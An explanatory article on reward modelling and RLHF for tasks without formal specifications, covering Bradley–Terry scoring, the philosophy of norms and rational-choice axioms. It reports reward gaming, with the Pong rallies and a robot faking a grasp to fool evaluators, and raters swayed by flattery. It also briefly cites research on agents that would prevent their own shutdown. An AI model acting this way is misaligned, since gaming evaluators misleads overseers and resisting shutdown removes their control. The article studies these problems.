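# Learning from human preferences where good performance is not formally specified

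## What reward modelling is and what it means to lack a specification

Reward modelling is a method of training an AI system on a score learned from human judgements. People compare pieces of the system's output, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system then trains to produce output that this model scores highly. Developers rely on it most for work whose quality people can judge but nobody has managed to define, such as advice, essays, ethical judgement and philosophical argument. The full procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

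Two tasks show what such work lacks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in the theory of computational difficulty. Roughly, the conjecture holds that a certain problem of meeting many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had its Lean certificate although almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs in the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture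 for years, told Aaronson that the paper was "horribly written", but this does not affect Lean's acceptance of the proof.

In such a case, people still have one job, which is to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. After that, the checker works without human help. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, noted that an earlier batch of OpenAI proofs still needed a mathematician to do this confirmation.

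The other task is to judge a critique of a philosophical argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts, rated by hand on scales from 0 to 1. One text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers think impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another, the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. They had good reason to prefer the second critique,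 because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs true means taking a moral stand, while reporting what she believes does not.

A formal specification is a criterion of success exact enough for a program to apply without further human judgement. "Lean accepts this file as a proof of this statement" meets that definition, but "this critique finds the real flaw" does not. A language model is also a program and can mark a critique, but human judgement is still the standard for whether its marks are right. When Cooper and colleagues had Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rate the critique that the humans had marked near zero, it gave 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The considered judgement of people who thought harder about the argument shows that those marks are mistaken. Human judgement is also the standard for a related benchmark of 1,461 arguments, built by the safety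 organisation Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI capabilities, reports each model's result on it as a correlation with expert ratings.

A task can lack a specification and still have a standard. The three raters plainly applied some norm, meaning a standard by which behaviour counts as correct or incorrect whether or not anyone can state it. Their agreement was unusually close, and raters agreed less on other items. For example, four raters scored the strength of a critique of approval voting from 0.55 to 0.94, though their overall marks stayed between 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues call the questions behind such texts conceptual, meaning that they have no accessible true answer and no agreed method, but argument can still make progress on them.

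Many requests mix demands that can be checked formally with demands that cannot. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert also prints two goldfish poems by different models and asks which is better, and no such code exists for that question. The Unique Games paper also has to meet both kinds of demand, since Lean can check whether the proof is correct but not whether the paper is readable.

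### From comparisons to a trained policy

A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, samples two answers to the same prompt, and asks a person which is better. Lambert points out that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people were more consistent when comparing than when assigning absolute scores. However, each choice records only that the person preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

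The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the common design that Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes, the reward model is itself a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a person prefers A is then

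P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores one point more than B. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 1 / 1.37, so the model predicts that people will choose A in 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The formula uses only the gap, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

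Fitting consists of adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

With the one-point gap above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Minimising the average loss over many thousands of comparisons pushes apart the scores of answers that people reliably distinguish and keeps the scores close when people waver between the answers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

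In the last step the language model that writes the answers, called the policy, trains against the reward model. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the starting model)

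where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have shifted, and β sets the price of shifting them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The choice of β therefore matters a great deal. At β = 1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. A preference that only 73% of comparisons bear out can thus become, in the trained policy, a near certainty.

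### How the method arose

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to write the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is hard to define formally in many applications, and that a system trained on a crude substitute tends to exploit its loopholes. They trace the idea of inferring the objective from comparisons to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Those early systems were small, and Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to use the idea with deep neural networks. Such networks may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than any person could supervise. The team therefore used a learned reward model to stand in for the person, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour.

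The team first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system and used only to measure results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system matched or beat the ordinary method on some games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

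The researchers then turned to behaviour for which the environment supplied no reward. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, made in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers gave this feedback themselves, whereas contractors had supplied most of it for the standard robotics tasks, so the backflip is weaker evidence that non-experts can teach new behaviour. Because there was no hidden reward to measure performance against, people could judge success only by watching the videos.

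OpenAI wrote a reward function for the backflip, although writers often cite it as a task for which nobody could. OpenAI published the code in a footnote, a short formula that mainly rewards backward rotation, and reported that it took two hours to devise. The robot trained on it did flip, but the result was "a lot less elegant" than the one that came from human feedback. The formula specified a backflip well enough, but it didn't capture the difference between a clumsy backflip and a good one. That problem is much closer to the difficulty with essays and advice.

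Researchers soon applied the method to language. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists summarisation, instruction following and question answering from web pages among the early successes, and credits the method with making the release of ChatGPT possible. Developers now use it as one of several training stages, including reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer.

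### Three senses of "principled"

Much of this procedure was chosen for convenience. Comparisons are cheap to collect, and people kept the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", because it worked in early systems. The procedure could be made more principled about measurement, authority or robustness, but success in one of these does not ensure success in the others.

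Measurement concerns whether the learned score estimates something well defined. If each answer has a fixed quality and people's choices follow the logistic formula, then enough varied comparisons will recover that quality up to an added constant. These conditions can fail in ways that show up in the data. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The formula implies that they will choose A over C 88% of the time. If most people in fact choose C over A, no set of scores fits the data, and the fitted scores are a compromise between inconsistent choices. Raheja and Pochhi report that human preferences do form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Judges may also disagree with one another, which makes it unclear whose preference the score describes.

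A measure has authority if it ought to guide behaviour. A reward model could predict its raters perfectly and still be a bad guide for training. If the raters of the Aunt Dahlia critiques had been hurried, and had mostly been fooled by the bad one, as Claude Opus 4 was, a reward model fitted to their choices would have measured their preferences accurately, and a policy trained against it would have learned to write bad critiques. Lambert connects this worry to the old point that no "ought" follows from an "is". That raters prefer one answer is a fact about raters. To conclude that a policy ought to produce such answers, a developer needs the further premise that these raters, asked in this way, are right. More data of the same kind cannot establish that premise. Even Lean depends on something similar, because a mathematician has to vouch that the formal statement is the right one.

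A reward model is robust if its score stays trustworthy once a policy trains against it. The model learns from answers that people have compared, but training moves the policy towards answers outside that set. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training on the video game Pong, the learned reward captured only part of the game. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations on which it had received no feedback, and could overestimate them. This is a simple case of over-optimisation, which means training against a learned score past the point where a higher score means better work.

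Authority and robustness can also fail together. In another experiment that OpenAI described, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Fresh human feedback did not prevent this, because the evaluators were fooled. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This was possible because everyone agreed on what grasping is and could recognise a fake once the lines were there. Similarly, the endless rallies in Pong showed up in the game's own score. A critique of a philosophical argument has no such score, so if a policy learns to write critiques that only look penetrating, someone has to find that out by reading them closely.

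## Finding out what kind of standard a task has

Before collecting any judgements, a developer has to work out why the task has no formal specification. Checking the work may cost too much. People who do the work well may be unable to explain how they tell good from bad, or they may disagree about what good work is. The quality of the work may also depend only on what somebody likes. A rater's choice of answer A over answer B looks the same in the data in each case, but it is evidence of different things. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what could show that the rater had made a mistake.

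Suppose raters have an hour to judge whether a model's summary of a 300-page inquiry report is accurate. Someone could establish whether it is by spending two days with the report. Each rating is evidence of how that longer check would come out, and the developer can run the check on a sample of summaries to learn how often raters are right. Adding raters can also help, under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each rater is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But if fluent summaries mislead the raters and each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions,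 and that the theorem also presupposes an objective fact to vote on.

Grammar has no such check. English speakers say "a lovely old wooden table" and stumble over "a wooden old lovely table", though few could state the rule. Their judgement is evidence of a shared norm. A rater who is tired or misreads the phrase can still be wrong, but she will usually correct herself on a second look. When one speaker disagrees with most others, the odd answer is probably a slip or reflects another dialect.

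Competent, well-informed people keep disagreeing about ethics and politics even after hearing each other out. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine developers asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most users say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but poor evidence of whether a model ought to write such stories, because that also depends on the law and the claims of copyright holders. If the developers instead asked what the model ought to do, each answer would be evidence of the rater's own moral view. It would be evidence of a correct answer only if one exists and the rater is well placed to recognize it, and people dispute both conditions.

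Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put part of this formally by distinguishing two tasks. One is to predict the distribution P(j | q, π), the probability that a member of a population π gives judgement j on a moral question q. The other is to produce a judgement with a valid derivation from the principles of a moral theory T and the relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. It might predict that 62% of some population would excuse a certain white lie but be unable to derive a verdict from any theory, or it might derive exactly what Kant's theory implies but be thirty percentage points off in predicting how many people would excuse the lie. Success at either task doesn't settle which theory to apply. Steingrüber and Baum call the resulting problem a justificatory gap. A developer who knew the right answer could cite it to defend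 the model's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know it may need a political justification, for example that the people affected had a say, and a rating then counts partly as a vote.

When a task is a matter of taste, a user's choice can hardly be wrong. If she prefers a jokey birthday message to a sentimental one, only a misclick or a later change of mind could count against her choice. Her choice is evidence of what she likes, but only weak evidence of what the next user likes. If 60% of users prefer jokes, a reward model fitted to everyone's choices will favour jokes, and a policy trained hard against that model will send them to the other 40% as well. For matters of taste, the person to ask is therefore the one who will receive the message.

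*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative group, whose decision gives developers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. Treating ratings as evidence makes sense for checking accuracy or grammar. The case for treating raters as an authority is stronger when the standard is disputed, and on matters of taste each person has authority over what suits them.

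Developers cause confusion when they do not decide which of these they want. Coyne discusses OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, but they told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, their own sense of harm or the community's, and Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why raters often agree so little. Most real outputs also involve more than one standard. A letter of condolence can get the dead man's name wrong, contain a grammatical mistake, offer religious comfort that some readers think is out of place, and have a tone that one widow likes and another does not. A single overall rating combines all of these, so Coyne recommends splitting it into separate dimensions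 and treating each in its own way.

### What a child learns in learning a language

Reward modelling is most promising for standards that people share but cannot state, because the standard exists and many people have learned it. *Learning Normativity* (Abram Demski, 2020) uses language as its main example. What people usually say is strong evidence of what is correct, but a child learning English also hears slips and false starts, and later reads typing errors, and has to treat these as mistakes. Suppose one writer in ten misspells "accommodate". A system that learns only to match the text it has seen, as a language model does in its first stage of training, will misspell the word about one time in ten. A system that learned the norm would aim to spell it correctly every time, as would most of the careless writers if someone asked them to check.

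Speakers recognise correct usage better than they produce it. They often notice their own mistakes just after making them, and can correct them. Demski thinks this is how a learner could surpass its teachers, since the people who supply flawed examples can also say which ones are flawed. It also gives superhuman performance a fairly clear meaning, because people could recognise text with immaculate grammar and unusually clear arguments as better than their own by standards they already hold.

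Rules also help, but they are incomplete. Linguists have spent careers looking for the rules of languages that any six-year-old speaks, and the rules they can state usually hold, but not always. Demski concludes that no known set of rules and no body of text defines correct grammar, and that even people's judgements do not quite define it, though all of these are very informative about it. Demski therefore refuses to treat any feedback, including approval, as a gold standard, and wants learners that can later decide that a teacher was wrong.

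The spelling example shows that learning a norm differs from imitation, and it also differs from learning someone's values. A teacher may hate English spelling and wish that everyone wrote "enuf", but will still mark "enuf" as wrong in a pupil's essay. The mark is evidence of how English is spelled, even though it conflicts with what the teacher wants. Demski's explanation is that norms come out of a complex negotiation among many people, so they need not maximise any set of values.

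One reader of Demski's essay suggested that rules might fail mainly because languages change, and that if French stopped changing, the Académie française could probably write a pretty good set of rules for it. Demski answered that speakers of an unchanging English could still state some of its rules but never all of them. But Demski accepted that endlessly correcting usage changes it, at least in the sense that what people write and what they think proper both shift. If most writers kept misspelling "accommodate" for a century, dictionaries would list the new spelling. Usage can therefore make a form correct as well as give evidence about it, so the line between norm and habit is less sharp than the example first suggests.

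People also disagree about how far human judgement can differ from the standard itself. Bridgers, in an online discussion of alignment, holds that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. On this view, if no human would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for judging, the action is not in line with human values. This is compatible with much of what Demski says, because Bridgers is talking about judgement under the best conditions, and developers mostly have only ordinary judgement to work with.

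Grammar is an easy case, though, because almost every child masters it, so competent judges are common and mostly agree. It is much less clear that philosophical argument has a comparable group of judges, although the three raters of the Aunt Dahlia critiques did agree closely.

### Whether such a norm can be written down

If grammar lacks a complete set of rules only because linguists have not finished, the missing rules can be written later. In ethics, there are arguments that nobody could ever write a complete set. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, begins with kindness. A kind person reliably sees what a situation calls for, including when sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights. McDowell thinks it implausible that anyone with an adult moral outlook does this by deducing what to do from general principles and the facts. However carefully someone wrote those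 principles into a code, following it to the letter would sometimes seem wrong, even to a writer whose moral views had not changed.

Many people resist this because they assume that acting consistently means following a principle that someone could formulate. McDowell challenges that assumption with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, and insists that this is going on in the same way. Up to 1000 the pupil did exactly what we would have done, and no finite stretch of behaviour can rule out such a divergence later. McDowell doesn't question our confidence in ordinary pupils, but he argues that it rests on what people share, including a sense of what is similar to what, and not on a mechanism that learning the rule has set up in the pupil's head. Even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, so the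 fact that moral judgement openly depends on it is no objection to moral judgement.

The example of adding 2 removes a reason for insisting that a moral code must exist, but it does not prove that there is none. To argue that there is none, McDowell relies on how moral outlooks appear to "an unprejudiced eye" and on Aristotle's remark that general claims about conduct hold only for the most part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) raises the further difficulty that if competence with concepts never reduces to rules, this is true wherever people apply concepts or reason, so moral principles may be no worse off than principles of logic.

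Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, moral particularism, on which moral judgement does not depend on principles. His main premise is holism about reasons, the claim that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count against it in another, or have no weight. For example, the humour of a remark is often a reason to make it, but it may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive, and a stronger reason than usual if the company is too solemn.

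For a learned score, this can be put in symbols. Let F be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if not, and let O be 1 if it is offensive and 0 if not. A score of the form

aF + bO

gives humour the same bonus, a, whether or not the remark offends. To cancel the bonus for offensive remarks, the score needs an extra term:

aF + bO − aFO

Reward models are large neural networks and can represent interactions between features, but they must be trained on examples that show those interactions. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations and twenty make over a million, so raters will never see most combinations.

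The corrected score is still a formula, and generalists, who defend moral principles, make a similar reply to Dancy: reasons can interact in a regular way. Kant arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the moral law allows it, which combines holism with a principle. The philosophers McKeever and Ridge argue that nobody could reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of considerations, and a finite number of conditions affecting them, worked in a regular pattern. Richard Holton instead adds a qualification to the principles. He reads "lying is wrong" as the claim that if an act is a lie, "and that's it", then it is wrong, meaning that no other principle overrides this one in the case at hand. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Dancy answers that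 any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents", but a developer could still use an accidental regularity as long as it held.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one of the chief motives for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have long searched for true moral principles without producing any that won wide agreement. This is weak evidence that no such principles exist, since they might be too long or too hedged for anyone to have found, but it is better evidence that developers should not wait for them.

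This disagreement matters a lot for a learner that generalises from cases. If the principles are short, enough varied cases may pin them down, and the learner can apply them to cases unlike any it has seen. If they are long, the learner will do well on the exceptions that raters have labelled but may go wrong on others. Adding a hedge such as "that's it" to a principle is of limited help to a program, because seeing whether anything else in the case matters takes judgement. McDowell thinks there is no formula to recover. In his view, a pupil who has seen a few examples and heard some talk about them goes on correctly because of a shared human background, and it would be even harder to explain how the pupil could guess a hidden formula from so little. A language model may have picked up part of that background from human writing, but its agreement with people on the cases so far doesn't settle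 whether it will agree with them on later ones.

One remedy that makes sense on either view is to give the learner the reason along with the verdict. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) consider an AI therapist, for which they think it infeasible to write exhaustive rules. In their design, an adviser, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, responds to a wrong action by explaining why it was wrong and what kind of action was called for. Suppose the system changes the subject when a patient hints at self-harm. The adviser can point to the hint and say that the system should have assessed the risk. If the adviser only indicated a preference for a different reply, the learner would have to guess whether the problem was tone, length or the missed hint. The system builds up its reasons in an explicit logic, so the approach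 depends on the generalist hope that they will form a workable pattern. So far, Jahn and colleagues support the approach with worked scenarios and two proof-of-concept implementations.

### The norms of a role

A developer who has good cases and good reasons still has to decide what the cases are examples of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against an answer often given in writing about RLHF, that they are examples of human preferences and the system should satisfy those preferences. People's preferences shift with time and context, and some options are so unlike each other that a person has no settled preference between them. People also construct their preferences out of values and reasons, and adapt them to what is available and to what others expect, sometimes for the worse. When a person's preferences conflict over time, collecting more of them does not show which ones to serve. A system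 should not serve some preferences at all, such as an angry person's wish to hurt someone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training a system to meet the standards appropriate to its role. This is a narrower target than what is morally right, and it is far from clear how to train a system to do what is morally right. For a general-purpose system, the role is to be a good assistant. A good assistant is not too sure what the person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, such as between two careers, it helps them choose well without pretending to know which is better. It respects the values behind a request and leaves room for them to change, and it may refuse to help harm others. The system still has to learn what each user likes, which is separate from learning how to help.

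Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already do something like this. Developers usually ask raters how well a response follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than what the raters want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the answers goodness-of-a-kind judgements, and think a machine can learn an approximate standard from them. The difference between these judgements and personal preferences can matter a good deal. Someone with a weak business plan may prefer a reply that praises it, but still pick the frank reply when asked what a good adviser would write.

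But nobody has a formal specification of a good assistant either, and if McDowell is right, nobody could write one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest training systems to comply with human judgements of ideal assistance, so the developer still has to collect comparisons from raters and fit a score to them. Flattery that sways raters when they say what they like may also sway them when they say what a good adviser would write.

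Old roles such as nurse or editor at least have experienced practitioners, who have seen their judgements succeed and fail. The role of a general AI assistant is only a few years old, and the norms for human assistants assume human limits, such as being unable to advise millions of people at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms, and offer no definitive list themselves. Where these people have not agreed, a system could follow the norms they would agree to, but someone has to use judgement again to estimate what those are. Developers who train a system with RLHF still have to choose whose judgement to use. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, RLHF is a way of putting norms into a system, and either experts or the public could supply them.

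Even so, role norms are still distinct from preferences. Children also learn grammar from fallible speakers, and end up able to correct them. Asking raters about a role changes the question they answer, and so changes what counts as a mistake. A rater can hardly be wrong that she likes a flattering reply, but she can be wrong that a good adviser would send it, and a colleague who argues with her may convince her of that.

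## Testing judgements against the axioms of rational choice

Even a developer who has no view of the case, and so can't argue with a rater about it, can check whether the rater's judgements are consistent. If the rater ranks critique A above B, B above C, and C above A, then none of the three is best by her own ranking, whatever their merits. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a short list of such requirements, now called coherence axioms. The best-known list goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1944 what follows when a person's preferences meet these requirements.

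The axioms apply to lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too. Write X ≽ Y when a person likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y when she likes X more, and pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, states four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

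- Completeness: she can rank any two lotteries, if a tie counts as a ranking. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: her rankings carry over. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it decides the matter. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
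- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the ranking alone. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

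EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a patient asks a model about a rash, and a correct diagnosis has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0. If she is indifferent between a sure referral to a doctor and a diagnosis with a 90% chance of being correct, the referral has utility 0.9. She will then want a direct answer only if the model is right more than 90% of the time.

Lara Buchak explains in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory* that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences in utility are not. A difference in utility measures what risks a person would take to get the better outcome, whereas a difference in Bradley–Terry reward model scores measures how reliably people pick one answer over another. A developer who treats a learned score as a utility assumes that these two kinds of difference agree.

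The theorem constrains the form of a person's preferences but not their content. Buchak compares the axioms to logic, which can show that a set of beliefs is consistent but not that any of them is reasonable. Reversing every ranking in a set of preferences that meets the axioms produces another set that meets them, with −u in place of u. A rater who always prefers the worse critique therefore passes as easily as one who always prefers the better. The theorem also doesn't settle how to act on one's preferences, which is disputed in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the choice.

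Most preference data can test only one of the four axioms, transitivity. Comparisons between finished answers involve no lotteries, so they can't test independence or continuity. They can't test completeness either if the rater has to pick A or B, because she has no way to show that she can't rank them.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitivity is that people whose preferences run in a circle will pay for something they could have had for free. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a dean who has three job contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. A new recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title is worth the slightly lower salary to her. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with A. The dean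 charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

A recruit who foresees all this can avoid it. She knows that if she ever holds B she will pay to get back to A, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. She prefers C to that outcome, so she pays once for C and stops, which is no loss by her own preferences.

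Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to leave her with A and end the meeting. If she refuses, the dean will offer B, and if she refuses that, C. If she refuses everything, she keeps A for free. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. When the dean offers B, then, she is in effect choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the start she is in effect choosing between B and A less $20, and despite her foresight she pays this time, as long as she prefers A to B by more than $20.

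Deans like this are rare, but Gustafsson uses the loss as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences themselves, not as a prediction that people with circular preferences will lose money in practice. In reward modelling the problem is more direct, because a rater with circular preferences over three answers would prefer another answer to whichever one the policy learns to give.

Ruling out cycles is a little weaker than requiring transitivity. Gustafsson's example is someone who cares only about taste and can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent in the two close comparisons but not in the third, which breaks transitivity without forming a cycle. Raters will do the same with essays that differ by a few words, probably because they can't detect such small differences and not because they are confused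 about what they want.

### Gaps in a ranking

Philosophers have long doubted completeness. Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer that option. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

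A forced choice hides gaps in a rater's preferences, but a developer can look for them by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose a rater, asked several times, picks a frank letter about as often as a gentle one. An editor then slightly improves the frank letter, and the rater picks the new version over the old one 95% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the original letters have equal scores and the improved letter scores 2.9 points more than either, so she should also pick it over the gentle letter 95% of the time. If she still picks the improved letter over the gentle one only about half the time, no set of scores fits her choices.

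Gaps can also expose people to a money pump, but they can avoid it by following a policy that Thornley describes. They never choose something they like less than an option they have already turned down. Without this policy, the owner of the egg might swap it for the album, which she likes no less, and then pay a dollar to swap back, since she doesn't prefer keeping the album. She would have lost a dollar, though nothing in her preferences forced her to make either swap. If she follows the policy, she keeps the album, because paying to get the egg back would leave her with something she likes less than the egg she gave up. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades.

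Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind, on the principle that only the options still open should guide a choice. Once the egg is gone, it is a sunk cost. From this principle and some others, Gustafsson constructs a sequence in which the owner has to lose. She receives up to four offers, each only if she has refused the one before:

1. Keep the egg, pay $1 and stop.
2. Keep the egg, pay $2 and stop.
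3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg for free. She again reasons backwards. At offer 4 she might well pay $1 for the album, since she can't rank the album less $1 against the egg. To avoid that, she would take the free album at offer 3. At offer 2 she would then be choosing between the album and the egg less $2, which she can't rank either, so she might pay the $2. To avoid that, she pays $1 at the start.

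Thornley's policy defeats this sequence as well. Someone who follows it will not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay for the album after refusing it for free, so she can safely turn down the first offer. The dispute is therefore about whether past refusals may count in later choices. Gustafsson is right that a rejected option is no longer available and can look irrelevant. But remembering it does the owner no harm and protects her from loss, which seems a good enough reason to remember it. Thornley is arguing against the claim, common in writing about AI safety, that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because otherwise they would be open to exploitation. The policy is a strong reply to that claim, since a capable system could easily follow it. The dispute matters a great deal because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, and Gustafsson finds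 only something close to a money pump for continuity.

Giving up completeness makes it harder to keep other plausible axioms. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible theory that allows incomplete preferences will break transitivity if it also says one shouldn't prefer an option to a rival that never does worse. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) derives a similar conflict between incomplete preferences, independence and another plausible principle.

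Some researchers would deliberately build agents that violate an axiom. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's result that an agent whose preferences meet several conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, will choose to prevent its own shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would drop continuity, so that no amount of useful work could outweigh an instruction to shut down. A human rater who thinks that no gain in helpfulness justifies even a tiny chance of leaking someone's medical records also violates continuity, but her judgement may accurately reflect what she prefers.

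### The Allais choices

Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lays out the choices in columns. With the usual sums of money, they look like this:

| Lottery | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
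| L3 | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

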